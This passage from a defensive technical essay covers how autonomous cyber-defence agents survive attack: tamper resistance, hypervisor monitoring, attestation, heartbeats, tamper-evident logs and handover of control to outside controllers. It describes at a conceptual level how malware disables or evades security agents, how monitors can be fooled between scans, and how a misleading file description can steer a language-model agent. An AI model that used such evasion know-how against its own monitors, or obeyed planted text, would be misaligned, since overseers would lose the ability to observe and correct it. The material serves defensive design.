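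Self-defence is still worth having, because it slows the attacker and may force them to reveal themselves. Ordinary programs rarely try to stop a security agent, so an attempt to do so is much stronger evidence of an attack than most alarms and will often justify isolating the host at once. The Singapore agency advises organisations to look for unusual attempts to end security programs or disable logging. The agent has to respond to the first attempt, because a second may disable it. It also has to make exceptions for its own updates and for administrators who are replacing it, and an attacker may imitate either.

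An agent can also disable itself. Kott would allow it to enter a fail-safe mode or self-destruct, but only when it can find no other way to avoid harming the host. This would stop a faulty or captured agent from misusing its privileges. However, an attacker who learned what triggers self-destruction could set it off deliberately and remove the agent without defeating it.

### Protections built into Windows

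Windows can run a security product as a protected process. Microsoft's *Protecting anti-malware services* explains that unprotected programs then cannot insert code into the product or write to its memory. Most code libraries that the product loads must also carry a suitable signature. This is an obstacle to malware that has administrator rights but has not reached the kernel. However, the kernel enforces the protection, so code in the kernel can remove it. According to ESET, ending protected processes is one of the usual aims of tools that exploit drivers.

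Designers can also split an agent into several processes that restart one another. But The Gentlemen's main tool runs its shutdown attempts in a loop, so an agent that only restarts may be stopped again immediately.

A driver blocklist stops Windows from loading drivers with known flaws. The 54 driver-based tools that ESET counted used only 35 drivers, so a list with 35 entries could in principle have stopped about 60 per cent of all the tools ESET was tracking. In practice, attackers often switch to another driver and change little else. ESET cites a case in which attackers produced more than 2,500 versions of one flawed driver, all with signatures that Windows still accepted. In another case, attackers used a driver whose publisher's certificate had expired and been revoked.

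A longer blocklist also risks breaking legitimate software that depends on the listed drivers. Some drivers cannot be listed at all. Blocking the driver from the August finding, for example, would disrupt Defender itself, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Defender's Own Driver Can Be Weaponized to Delete Security Software* (2026). On a host without a connection, the list also becomes outdated as attackers adopt new methods within days.

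An allowlist is stricter because Windows loads only the drivers that the owner has approved. The Singapore agency recommends using one. Allowlists suit vehicles and drones, whose hardware rarely changes, better than offices where people connect new printers and headsets. An allowlist does not help if an approved driver has a flaw.

Early loading deals with malware that tries to start before the agent. Windows lets an approved security product load a small driver early in the boot process to check the drivers that load after it. Windows also uses this driver to establish which programs belong to the product, so protected status depends on it. But early loading does little against an attacker who gains administrator rights hours after boot, and it fails if hostile code runs before the driver.

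Microsoft also plans to turn on memory integrity, a feature that protects the kernel from attack, as Giret (2026) reports in *Microsoft Will Soon Enable Memory Integrity Protection on Eligible Windows 11 PCs*. Memory integrity uses the processor's virtualisation hardware to check code before it can run in the kernel. This makes unsigned kernel malware much harder to use, but a signed driver with an undiscovered flaw can pass the check.

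Each of these measures stops some attacks, but an intruder who fails can try again. ESET has seen one gang bring several tools, and sometimes dozens, to a single break-in. If the agent stops each tool 95 per cent of the time and the results are independent, an attacker who tries 20 tools still has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will work. ESET argues that blocking an individual step has value only if defenders respond quickly and decisively. On an isolated host, the agent has to respond itself, and blocking 19 attempts achieves little if it treats each one as a separate minor event.

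### Moving security products out of the kernel

After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft began work on letting security products run in user mode, where ordinary applications run and a crash normally ends only the program that crashed. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised better reliability and easier recovery, and described a private trial with security vendors. The resulting Windows endpoint security platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

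The platform keeps some security code in the kernel. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a technical examination by a pseudonymous researcher, found that Microsoft supplies a kernel driver that handles 45 types of event. A security product in user mode gives this driver rules. When a program starts or tries to change a file, for example, the driver compares the event with the rules and can notify the product or block the event. Before the driver accepts any rules, it checks the product's credentials and whether the product is running as a protected process.

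This is close to the split between a small enforcer and a large judge. Vendors can keep their complicated and frequently changing code outside the kernel and share one Microsoft component inside it. Tony Anscombe of ESET told Channel Dive that the 2024 outage would probably have been much less severe if CrowdStrike's process had run in user mode, because Windows can restart a user-mode program without restarting the computer. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform can also restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup. However, a flaw in Microsoft's driver could affect every product that relies on it.

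The move may also reduce what an agent can observe. A product with its own driver can collect whatever its designers think useful, but one on the platform depends on the events Microsoft chooses to provide. The first release covers areas such as files, processes and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. DbgMan's list of event types does not include network connections, so a product has to monitor those by other means. A product outside the kernel is also less able to look for malware inside it.

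Yosifovich warned before the release that user-mode products would learn of new programs too late and work more slowly. The platform partly addresses the first concern, because its driver can block a program from starting. But the vendor can write rules only for what it anticipates. If a decision needs further analysis in user mode, the product has to delay the program or risk letting it act. Anscombe fears that customers who notice a slowdown will turn protections off.

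Resistance to tampering is the most disputed point. Tang's warning about equal privilege applies most strongly to a product in user mode, where most malware also runs. Protected status and the driver's checks give the product an advantage over that malware, but not over malware in the kernel. A vendor's own kernel driver would put the agent on the same level as kernel malware, but equal privilege has never been a reliable defence there either. Moving the agent out of the kernel therefore makes less difference against a capable attacker than the debate suggests, while every host benefits from the added stability every day.

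That gain is still mostly a prediction. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products on the platform for late 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix, TrendAI and Microsoft's Defender planned to follow in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel protection, so some products will probably use both. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Boosts Device Security*, ESET makes its support conditional on measurable improvements in stability. Nobody can assess those until the products have been in ordinary use for some time.

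### Hiding the agent

Another way for the agent to survive is to conceal itself, as AICA requires. The methods Kott lists include disguising the agent's network traffic, giving misleading answers to programs that probe the system, and setting up decoys.

ESET's findings suggest that giving an agent's processes a different name on every host could protect it against automated attacks. The Gentlemen's main tool finds its targets by comparing the names of running processes with a fixed list, so it would not find this agent. The attacker would then have to examine the machine more closely, which takes time and may set off an alarm.

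Hiding the agent is much less useful against an attacker who has studied the product. The agent has to read telemetry, use memory and processor time, and store its knowledge somewhere, and changing its name hides none of this. Malware in the kernel can see which programs have registered for notifications about new processes and files. The agent also reveals its presence whenever it acts, since an intruder whose program stops will look for the cause. Some attacks, such as cutting off all of the host's outgoing traffic, do not require finding the agent.

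AI may narrow the advantage over automated attacks as well. ESET describes a tool, probably written with AI, that tries several known weak points in turn until one works. An AI agent controlling the attack could also look for any program that behaves like a defender, whatever its name.

Concealment also conflicts with the protections Windows offers. To run as a protected process, the agent needs a registered service and signed files, which both help identify it. An agent that hides completely has to give up this protection, and may look like malware to other security software and the host's administrators. The Gentlemen already disguise their tools with the names and icons of security companies. If genuine agents use unfamiliar names, staff will find it harder to tell them from these fakes.

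Designers can avoid some of these problems by keeping secret only what they can vary between hosts, such as process names, decoy locations and the exact timing of checks. An attacker who buys the product and takes it apart will learn that these features exist but not their values on a particular machine. The secrecy lasts only until the attacker gains enough privilege on that machine to read the values, but it gives the agent time to detect the intrusion and respond.

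## Running the agent outside the operating system and checking that it is intact

Malware that controls the kernel can disable or deceive any agent that depends on that kernel. De Lucia and colleagues therefore require the agent to run outside the operating system it protects, but on the same device. It must be on the device because a sensor elsewhere on the network cannot read the host's files.

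One proposed design calls for hardware to separate the agent from the operating system, but it also describes an agent that runs in a container and can move between devices. An agent packaged like AICAproto21 needs a stronger boundary than a container, because containers normally share the host's kernel and malware in that kernel could still reach the agent.

### Four places to run the agent

A hypervisor is a layer of software beneath the operating system that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. The computer's ordinary operating system can run in one virtual machine and the agent in another. The agent can also run in a hardware-protected area of the processor, on a separate chip in the same device, or on a network sensor.

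| Placement | What it can read | What it can change | What an attacker must break | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | The host's memory, processor state, disks and traffic | It can pause the host, lock memory and block devices | The hypervisor or the system that manages it | Some slowdown and another layer to maintain |
| Protected area of the processor | Its own memory or a whole virtual machine, depending on the design | Its own data or a whole virtual machine, depending on the design | The processor's protection or its trusted firmware | Special hardware and delays when switching in and out |
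| Separate chip | Main memory and, on a network card, traffic | Traffic, and memory if the host's settings allow it | The chip's own software or its login | Extra hardware and power |
| Network sensor | Traffic only | Traffic that passes through it | The sensor, or its ability to interpret the traffic | Extra equipment, but no load on the host |

*A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed monitoring a virtual machine from the hypervisor's level. The prototype, Livewire, could read the machine's memory and lock sensitive parts of its kernel against changes. The locks stopped every kernel backdoor tested and caused no measurable slowdown when nothing triggered them. If the monitor crashed, the hypervisor could pause the whole machine until the monitor restarted. Such a pause is safe on an office server but could cause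 an accident on a vehicle's control computer.

This arrangement relies on a hypervisor being harder to break than an operating system. *SoK: Introspections on Trust and the Semantic Gap* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014) compared the Xen hypervisor with the Linux kernel. Xen had about 0.5 million lines of code and 24 reported vulnerabilities over eight years, while Linux had 12 million lines and 903 vulnerabilities. The counts also depend on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities, but a smaller program gives an attacker fewer places to try.

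De Lucia and colleagues expect that malware will be unable to detect an agent outside the operating system. However, a hypervisor changes how long some operations take, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum consider it almost impossible to hide these differences. An attacker learns less from finding a hypervisor today, because Windows itself uses virtualisation for memory integrity, but the agent's actions can still reveal its presence.

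Some processors can protect an area from both the operating system and the hypervisor. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture can protect a whole virtual machine, so that a cloud company cannot read its customer's data. This also prevents a monitor in the hypervisor from inspecting the machine. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by putting the monitor in the small trusted program that manages the protected machines. Neither malware in the machine's kernel nor the hypervisor can alter the monitor, although the hypervisor can prevent the machine from running at all. The design requires changes to the trusted program, and no commercial hardware with this architecture was available when the researchers tested it.

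A separate chip has its own processor and memory, so it keeps working when the host's operating system fails. One example is Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card, which has 16 processor cores, runs its own copy of Linux, and can handle and modify all traffic to and from the host (*SkimROOT*, 2025). Many fast devices can also read and write main memory without involving the host's processor (*Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs*, 2026).

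Jain and colleagues describe an earlier card, Copilot, that copied the host's memory and sent it to a second computer for checking. Memory alone was not enough, because the card could not read the processor register that holds the memory map's location. The host can also restrict which memory a device can access. Another weakness of the BlueField-3 is that it accepts logins from the host, so if an administrator leaves the card's password there, malware may be able to use it.

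A network sensor is the easiest to isolate, but it can only infer what is happening inside the host. It can block a connection, but the program that opened it keeps running. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that an overloaded or crashed sensor usually lets traffic through unchecked, because blocking a shared connection would cut off many hosts at once.

### The semantic gap

An agent inside the operating system can get a list of running programs from it. A monitor outside sees only raw bytes in memory, and has to work out which bytes describe a program, a file or a connection. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap.

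To list the processes on a Linux machine, RealmEye starts with a processor register that points to the kernel's record of the current process. It reads the process's name and number at known positions in the record, then follows a link to the next record and repeats this until it returns to the first. The positions must match the exact kernel version. A new Linux version appears every two or three months and may change them, so someone has to keep the monitor's record of them up to date.

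In 2014, Jain and colleagues regarded reconstructing processes and files from an uncompromised system's memory as a largely solved engineering problem. Reconstructing them when malware has deliberately altered the records was still an open problem. Later work such as *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) replaces handwritten rules with machine learning. That may reduce the engineering work, but a model trained on memory from uncompromised systems could still misread altered records.

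Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye with Diamorphine, a rootkit (malware that hides itself and other programs). Diamorphine hid a test process from commands run inside the machine, but RealmEye found it in the kernel's process list. RealmEye also found that the rootkit had changed two entries in the system call table, which holds the addresses of the kernel code that handles requests such as listing a folder. It raised no false alarms on the clean system.

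Listing 50 processes took about 1.16 million processor cycles, and finding and checking the table took about 192 million. At two billion cycles a second, that is about 0.6 milliseconds and 100 milliseconds. The machine is frozen during each scan, which a cloud server would tolerate better than a controller that has to react within milliseconds. Each command sent from outside also took about half a millisecond. Qu and colleagues took these measurements on a simulator that did not model the processor's caches, so times on real hardware could differ considerably.

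Diamorphine was a fairly easy target because it left the kernel's process list intact. Jain and colleagues describe malware that removes a process from that list while the process continues to run, which is possible because Linux uses a different structure to decide which process runs next. This contradicts Qu and colleagues' argument that a hidden process must remain in the list because the kernel still runs it, and RealmEye's list check would miss such a process. Its table check may have a similar weakness, because some attackers leave the original table untouched and make the kernel use a different one.

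A monitor can make such tricks harder by comparing records that ought to agree. Livewire compared the list of processes the machine reported with the list it had rebuilt from memory, which exposed every rootkit in the test that hid processes. A monitor can also check whether the memory map the processor is using belongs to any listed process. If it doesn't, the processor is running something missing from the list.

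Malware can also act between scans. Jain and colleagues cite a system that needed 50 milliseconds per scan and kept the slowdown to 1 per cent by scanning every five seconds. Malware that leaves traces in memory for only one second would escape detection about 80 per cent of the time, or always if it could predict the scans. RealmEye therefore has a mode in which the monitor chooses the scan times itself, without disclosing them in advance. A monitor can also prevent changes by locking memory, as Livewire did, but it cannot lock everything because the kernel must constantly modify much of its own data.

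Repairing the host from outside is harder than monitoring it. A hypervisor can easily pause a whole virtual machine, but to remove one malicious program, the agent must find all the program's files and stop it without corrupting the kernel's records. *Emerging Security Challenges of Cloud Virtual Infrastructure* (2016) concludes that removing malware and handling encrypted traffic will still require an agent inside the machine. A practical design may therefore need a helper program inside the operating system, where malware can attack it.

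### Checking what the host has loaded

Wherever the agent runs, its owners need to know that nobody has replaced it. Remote attestation lets another computer, the verifier, check which software a host loaded at startup. The check depends on a root of trust, a small component that everything else relies on and that no lower component can check. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes roots of trust for measuring software from those for storing secrets such as keys.

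A typical attestation works as follows:

1. When the host starts, code that nobody can change runs first. It computes a hash of the next piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and then starts that software.
2. Each piece measures the next in the same way, from the firmware through the kernel to the agent. A security chip combines each measurement with its stored value: new value = hash(old value, measurement). Software can add measurements but cannot remove one without restarting the host.
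3. The verifier sends the host a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge and the stored value with a private key that never leaves the hardware.
5. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then checks the signature and the challenge, so an attacker cannot replay an old report.
6. The verifier compares the stored value with the values it expects from approved software. If they differ, it can refuse the host access or raise an alarm.

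If an attacker replaces the agent's file and restarts the host, the altered agent has a different hash, so the final value no longer matches. The altered agent cannot hide the change because the kernel measured it before it ran.

Apple and Google offer services that let a company's server check that a phone is running the genuine app on an unmodified system. A security agent is harder to check this way because it changes often. The verifier needs the correct hash for every approved version, or it will reject a host that has just installed an update. A matching hash also proves only that the software is an approved version, which may still have flaws.

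An isolated host cannot reach its usual verifier, but a neighbouring computer on the same vehicle could do the verifying instead if it already holds the list of approved values. The security chip can also make a simple check without any outside connection, releasing a secret key only if the stored value is correct. An altered agent could not then decrypt its data or sign messages.

### Why a correct report can be out of date

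Suppose the host starts at 9:00 with a genuine agent, and the program from the invoice takes control of the agent's memory at 10:00. At 10:05 the verifier sends a new challenge. The chip signs it and returns the measurements from 9:00, which are all correct. The challenge proves that the signature is new, but the measurements were taken before the program took control.

In the envelope that Kang and colleagues propose, a fresh attestation can help to justify letting the agent isolate a live server. If "fresh" refers only to the signature, a host with a captured agent could pass the check, which could give that agent more authority. Joia Neto and colleagues confirm that the attestation services now in use on phones measure software only as it loads and do not check its later behaviour.

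Runtime attestation repeats or extends the checks while the software runs. The simplest kind hashes the agent's code in memory again, which reveals whether malware has changed it. But an attacker can also misuse the existing code. For example, malware might corrupt an address stored in memory so that the agent skips the instructions that raise an alarm. The hash stays the same because the code is unchanged.

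Control-flow attestation is designed to detect this. It records the jumps a program makes from one part of its code to another, and the verifier checks whether the original program could have made them in that order. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (2024) also describes data-flow attestation, which checks how a program's data has moved and changed. *HPCCFA* (2026) stresses that control-flow attestation reveals a forbidden jump but does not prevent it, so an attacker may do the damage before the verifier reads the report.

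Recording every jump can be very slow. Joia Neto and colleagues built ARA, which keeps the record in a protected part of the program's own memory. A Python test took about 1.1 seconds with ARA and 55.5 seconds when a separate process kept the record, because the processor then had to switch between the two processes at every recorded jump. No commercial processor yet had the protection feature that ARA needs, so the researchers used a similar instruction to estimate the delay it would add on a real chip.

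ARA also assumes that the kernel remains trustworthy after the check at startup, so it can protect an agent from an attacker who has taken over one program, but not from one who has reached the kernel. Defending against kernel malware requires a monitor beneath the kernel, such as RealmEye, but such a monitor brings back the semantic gap. Even perfect control-flow attestation would pass an intact agent that received false telemetry, followed its normal steps and concluded that all was well.

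### Heartbeats and missing reports

A heartbeat is a short message that the agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. A monitor raises an alarm if the messages stop. The interval determines how long an outage can last before anyone notices.

Suppose the agent sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm when three in a row are missing, allowing ten seconds for delays. In the worst case, malware stops the agent just after it has sent a heartbeat. The next three are due after 60, 120 and 180 seconds, so the alarm comes after 190 seconds. In general, if the interval is R, the number of missing messages is k and the allowance is g, the longest undetected outage is:

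kR + g

With a heartbeat every five minutes, the delay before an alarm would be 15 minutes and 10 seconds. An attacker who can restart the agent within that time may avoid triggering an alarm. Since ransomware gangs often disable the agent just before they encrypt files, even three minutes may be enough for serious damage.

Raising the alarm after one missing heartbeat instead of three would reduce the longest outage from 190 to 70 seconds but cause many more false alarms. If the network loses 1 per cent of heartbeats at random, each host would cause about 14 false alarms a day. Waiting for three missing heartbeats reduces this to about one every two years per host. Real networks tend to lose several messages in a row, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

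Kott and colleagues expect jamming and radio silence on a battlefield, so a missing heartbeat there may be weak evidence that the agent has failed. Regular messages would also make the agent easier to find. De Lucia and colleagues suggest splitting its messages into small pieces and blending them into ordinary traffic, but this doesn't protect against jamming. A hypervisor or separate chip on the same device can receive heartbeats without using the radio. It can record an outage or restart the agent, although a restart may not help if the malware is still there.

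Heartbeats do not reveal that malware has taken control of an agent if it leaves the agent running. The agent can sign each message with a key held in hardware, so that malware cannot copy the key. But malware that controls the agent can still use the hardware to sign messages, so the reports continue normally.

The monitor can create a harmless test file at unpredictable times and raise an alarm if the agent fails to report it. An agent can check its own telemetry in the same way. This works unless the malware recognises the tests.

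### Logs the agent cannot rewrite

When investigators learn that an agent was subverted, they need to find out when it happened and which of its decisions to distrust. Kang and colleagues require every decision to be recorded in a store that the agent cannot rewrite. Each record includes the alert, the model and policy versions, the confidence score, the commands, and any human override.

A hash chain makes changes to such a log detectable. Each new entry includes a hash computed from the entry itself and the previous hash:

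hash₁ = H(entry₁), hash₂ = H(hash₁, entry₂), hash₃ = H(hash₂, entry₃)

If someone alters the first entry, its hash and all the later hashes change, so an investigator who recomputes the chain will find that it no longer matches. But an attacker who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every hash after it, which leaves a consistent chain. The attacker can also delete the most recent entries. The host therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the attacker cannot reach.

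For agents that may take serious actions, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel, a connection whose hardware carries data out of the host and nothing back. Malware on the host can still send false log entries, but it cannot use the channel to change or delete those already stored. On a vehicle without a radio link, the receiver could be a separate chip with its own storage. Designers need to plan for that storage filling up, since an attacker could generate thousands of events to push out the older ones.

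Completeness is harder to guarantee than integrity. Kang and colleagues give an example in which they accept the evidence if at least 95 per cent of the required items are available. An attacker could suppress one item in 20 without failing that test, and the missing item might be the command that disabled the agent. Numbering the entries makes such gaps visible, but it does not help if malware stops an entry from being created.

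### What isolation leaves unchanged

An agent outside the operating system still reads data that attackers can control. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warn that malware might turn a list in the kernel into an endless loop, so that a monitor reading it never finishes. Malformed data might also let the attacker run code in the monitor. They therefore separate the complicated part that interprets memory from the hypervisor and give it as little privilege as possible, so that the hypervisor can still contain the damage if an attacker takes over that part.

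With this arrangement, the owners rely on a smaller hypervisor, trusted firmware or a security chip instead of a whole operating system, but the agent is as likely to make wrong decisions as before. A false product description in a malware file can mislead a language model in a separate virtual machine just as it would on the host. Forged traffic can still make the agent block its update server, and attestation would correctly show that the approved agent had done it.

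Isolating the agent can make its wrong decisions more harmful. An administrator logged in to the machine can usually restart a program that an ordinary agent has stopped, but cannot overrule an agent that pauses the whole machine from the hypervisor. An isolated agent therefore still needs limits on its actions, and the hypervisor has to enforce them because the operating system no longer can.

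## When the host needs outside help and how control is handed over

Even a well-protected agent will meet attacks it cannot defeat. In an outside intervention, a person or system beyond the attacked host detects the attack, repairs the host or takes control of it. The owners must decide in advance what triggers an intervention and who may then give orders. An attacker may impersonate whoever is intervening, trigger an unnecessary intervention, or cut the connection partway through one.

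### Resilience by design and by intervention

Kott, Golan and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Resilience*, compare two ways for a system to recover from a successful attack. A system with resilience by design recovers through its own parts, while resilience by intervention depends on an outside actor. Similarly, most people can cope with some distress by themselves but may need a therapist in a crisis.

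The boundary of a networked system is often unclear, so the paper proposes two tests. The first is integration, or how closely and constantly the parts that provide recovery and the rest of the system rely on each other. Physical distance doesn't matter, since a computer thousands of miles away can belong to the system. The second is authority, or who decides whether, when and how to act. The paper applies both tests to three arrangements for a self-driving car.

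| Arrangement | Integration | Authority | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside company monitors a private car and warns its owner, who takes it to any repair shop | Loose, because the owner can easily change company | With the company and the shop | Intervention |
| A software agent on the car detects and counters attacks | Tight, because the agent serves only that car | With the agent, which asks the owner when it can | Design |
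| A taxi company's depot monitors its cars, safely disables suspect ones, sends out repair teams and inspects every car every few hours | Tight, because the cars cannot operate without the depot | Within the company | Design |

The third result depends on treating the depot and the taxis as one system. For a single taxi, the depot is still outside help, because malware that controls the taxi does not automatically control the depot. But the company has arranged this help in advance, so the depot already has access to the taxi, clean software for it and the authority to stop it. A repair shop chosen after the attack starts with none of these.

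Kott and colleagues argue that a system needs both an onboard agent and outside help to be resilient. Outside help could come too late for a car on a motorway, so even a fairly weak agent on board would make it safer. But sooner or later an attack will exceed the agent's abilities. Help can then come from many sources, and the researchers think it fairly likely that at least one could solve a problem that the others could not.

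If five rescuers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83 per cent of the time. That figure is too optimistic if all five have to use the same connection, because an attacker who blocks it stops them all. Each rescuer that can repair the host also gives the attacker another account to steal.

### How long an agent can hold out

A model from the US Army Research Laboratory helps estimate when an attack exceeds the agent's abilities. *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience* (Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove, 2023) considers a military supply vehicle under attack by malware on its internal network. "Bonware" is the paper's term for everything on board that resists the attack, including physical features such as a cooling system that is slow to overheat.

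F is the vehicle's working capacity, the rate at which it gets its task done, and F_N is the normal value. M measures the impact of the malware and B the impact of the defence. The model is:

dF/dt = (F_N − F)B − FM

The first term is the rate of recovery, which is proportional to the capacity already lost. The second is the rate of damage, which is proportional to the capacity that remains. If M and B stay constant, capacity settles at the level where the two terms are equal:

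(F_N − F)B = FM, so F = F_N B / (M + B)

The share of normal capacity that the vehicle loses is then:

(F_N − F) / F_N = M / (M + B)

In the paper, the denominator on the left side of this last formula is the remaining capacity F. It should be F_N, because dividing by F would give M/B.

A defence as strong as the malware therefore keeps the host at half its normal capacity, and keeping it at 90 per cent requires a defence nine times as strong as the malware. In general, an agent can permanently hold a share q of normal capacity only if the defence's strength B is at least Mq/(1 − q), where M is the malware's strength. If the host needs more capacity than the agent can hold, it will eventually need outside help.

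Kott and colleagues assume that remote help is impossible, as it would be under radio silence. The following example extends their model to include it, using invented values. Normal capacity is 1, M is 0.3 per minute and B is 0.1 per minute, so capacity tends towards 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Starting from normal, capacity after t minutes is:

F(t) = 0.25 + 0.75e^(−0.4t)

Capacity falls below half after 2.7 minutes. At minute 10, when capacity is 0.26, an outside team arrives and adds 0.5 to B. Capacity is back at half about a minute later. The table compares this case with a host that has no agent and one whose agent the malware disables at minute 2.

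| | Capacity at minute 10 | Work done in the first 10 minutes, in minutes of normal work | Time for outside help to restore half capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works throughout | 0.26 | 4.3 | 1.0 minute |
| Malware disables the agent at minute 2 | 0.05 | 3.3 | 1.9 minutes |
| No agent | 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.9 minutes |

The agent cannot save the host here, but it leaves outside responders with five times as much capacity to start from as they would have without it. Nearly all of this benefit is lost if the malware disables the agent early. The main weakness of treating B as a constant is that a capable attacker will try to reduce it.

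The outside team also has to remove the malware. While M stays at 0.3, even the agent and the team together can raise capacity only to two-thirds. If the team removes the malware on arrival, so that M falls to zero, the host returns to 90 per cent capacity after about 3.3 minutes.

The model is suited to attacks that reduce performance. A spy who copies files without slowing the machine leaves F at its normal value, so a host that called for help only when F fell would never report the theft.

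### Measuring recovery on a simulated vehicle

In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) collected data for the model by linking a Toyota test rig containing vehicle control units to a military vehicle simulated in a game engine. Simulated malware on a simulated fan controller prevented the vehicle's engine cooling fan from switching off. The fan used about 50 horsepower, reducing the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter.

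The defence monitored the temperature of the engine coolant. When the reading was abnormal, the defence waited to rule out a brief fluctuation, then reinstalled the fan controller's software, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds.

Each run lasted 800 seconds. An attack at 283 seconds cut fuel efficiency by 10.76 per cent over the affected period, and one at 619 seconds cut it by 11.42 per cent. In the fitted model, recovery began 101 and 105 seconds after the malware took effect, so faster detection would have saved fuel.

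The fitted malware impact was 0.008 per second in both runs, and the defence impact was 0.048 in one and 0.046 in the other. The fitted model assumes that the malware's effect ends when the defence's effect begins, so the two never compete. The figures are therefore not evidence that the defence was about six times as strong as the malware, or that it could have held about 86 per cent of capacity against a continuing attack. A capable attacker might also falsify the temperature, obstruct the reinstallation or return afterwards, none of which this malware did.

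An agent would struggle to estimate M and B during an attack. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, generated data from known values and tried to recover those values from the data. Their fitted curve followed the data well, but it put the defence's initial impact at 0.54 when the true value was 0.30. An agent should therefore base a call for help on the capacity it can measure rather than on an estimate of whether it is winning.

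### Twenty-eight seconds without an answer

The AICA appendix about the imaginary agent Blue-17 describes what happens when an agent calls for help and hears nothing. Its invented timeline includes these events:

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Malware enters the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and almost immediately contacts its command node |
| 3 | With no answer, it contacts two neighbours, Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
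| 5 | Both neighbours receive the message |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 | It diverts the malware's communications into a honeypot |
| 23 | A reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid signature |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines Blue-23 |
| 28.3 | It starts to overwrite Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

Blue-17 disguises its message to the command node, splits it into pieces and sends them by different routes. The node's network address also changes over time, in a sequence that every agent can calculate, so that the enemy has trouble finding it. These precautions don't help if the enemy jams all the routes.

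A ten-second wait may be reasonable or far too long, depending on the speed of the attack. In the capacity model, malware with an impact of 0.3 per minute would reduce an undefended host's capacity by about 5 per cent in that time, while an impact of 0.3 per second would reduce it by 95 per cent. A fixed waiting time is therefore risky, and the agent should act sooner if the host's condition is deteriorating quickly.

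De Lucia and colleagues, who devised the scenario, write that a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident in both its detection and its response, while a less autonomous agent can refer doubtful cases to a human analyst. Neither design covers Blue-17's situation, because it has a doubtful case and nobody to refer it to. Its choice of a honeypot is sensible, because the diversion limits the malware and would be fairly easy to undo if the alarm proved false, but its treatment of Blue-23 is much harder to defend.

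### Whether a bad signature justifies attacking a neighbour

An invalid signature shows that a message does not match the key and contents that the receiver expects. Blue-17 should reject such a message, but the invalid signature does not prove that Blue-23 has been captured. Someone who has never gained access to Blue-23 could have forged the message, interference could have damaged it, or one of the agents could have an outdated key. An attacker who has captured Blue-23 and can use its key can send messages with valid signatures.

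The bad signature is weak evidence that Blue-23 is compromised. For illustration, Blue-17 might put the chance of compromise at 5 per cent before the message arrives. If one in ten messages from a compromised agent has an invalid signature, and interference or forgery spoils one in 20 from a healthy agent, the bad signature raises the probability only to about 9.5 per cent. If the attacker forges so many messages that half of those that seem to come from healthy agents are invalid, the bad signature lowers the probability to about 1 per cent.

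If one bad signature were enough to condemn a neighbour, an attacker could remove an agent by forging a single message. The attacker could also send Blue-17 a badly signed message in Blue-23's name and Blue-23 one in Blue-17's name, and the two agents would then try to destroy each other.

Blue-17 has safer options. It can stop accepting advice from Blue-23, send it a new random challenge to sign, request a remote attestation, and ask Blue-19 whether it has noticed anything wrong. Kott and colleagues suggest that agents could give one another reputation scores based on their behaviour. The scores should count only behaviour that a valid signature or direct observation ties to the agent. Otherwise, forged messages would ruin a healthy agent's reputation.

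The scenario's method of rescue is dangerous too. The software that manages containers on Blue-23's device accepts the replacement because Blue-17 can prove its identity cryptographically. An attacker who had captured Blue-17 could use the same proof to replace a healthy neighbour with a hostile copy. De Lucia and colleagues suggest requiring several devices to approve before an agent copies itself to another machine. This would help unless the attacker could create fake agents to give the approvals (a Sybil attack).

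### What should trigger a handover

In a handover, authority over the defence passes from the agent to an outside controller. Four kinds of event could reasonably start one:

- The host's capacity is likely to fall below the minimum it needs.
- The agent fails an integrity check or stops sending heartbeats.
- The evidence justifies an action that the agent may not take alone.
- Malware returns after the agent has removed it.

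Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, propose a similar division for agents built on language models. The agent handles routine detection and response itself but hands people the ambiguous or high-impact cases, such as the suspected compromise of a critical system. On a host with an unreliable connection, an attacker has the most to gain from blocking the agent's request for help in these cases.

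The agent has to call for help before the situation is critical, because help takes time to arrive. In the capacity example, the host falls below half capacity after 2.7 minutes. If the controller needs two minutes to respond, the agent must call within about 45 seconds, while the host still has 81 per cent of its capacity. If the agent waited until capacity fell to 50 per cent, help would arrive two minutes too late.

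An agent that an attacker has taken over may never call for help, so the controller, or a monitor outside the host's operating system, must be able to start the handover without the agent's cooperation. The AICA requirements support this by letting a remote controller observe, direct and modify the agent's actions and update its software. They also require the agent to supply data that the controller can use to judge whether to trust it.

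Attackers can also trigger handovers to occupy the rescuers or to find out how they respond. A call for help alone should not reduce the agent's powers. The agent should keep defending the host until a controller has proved its identity and taken over. If there is good evidence that the agent has been captured, the host should instead enter a safe state, a reduced mode in which the agent has little authority.

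### Proving who is giving the orders

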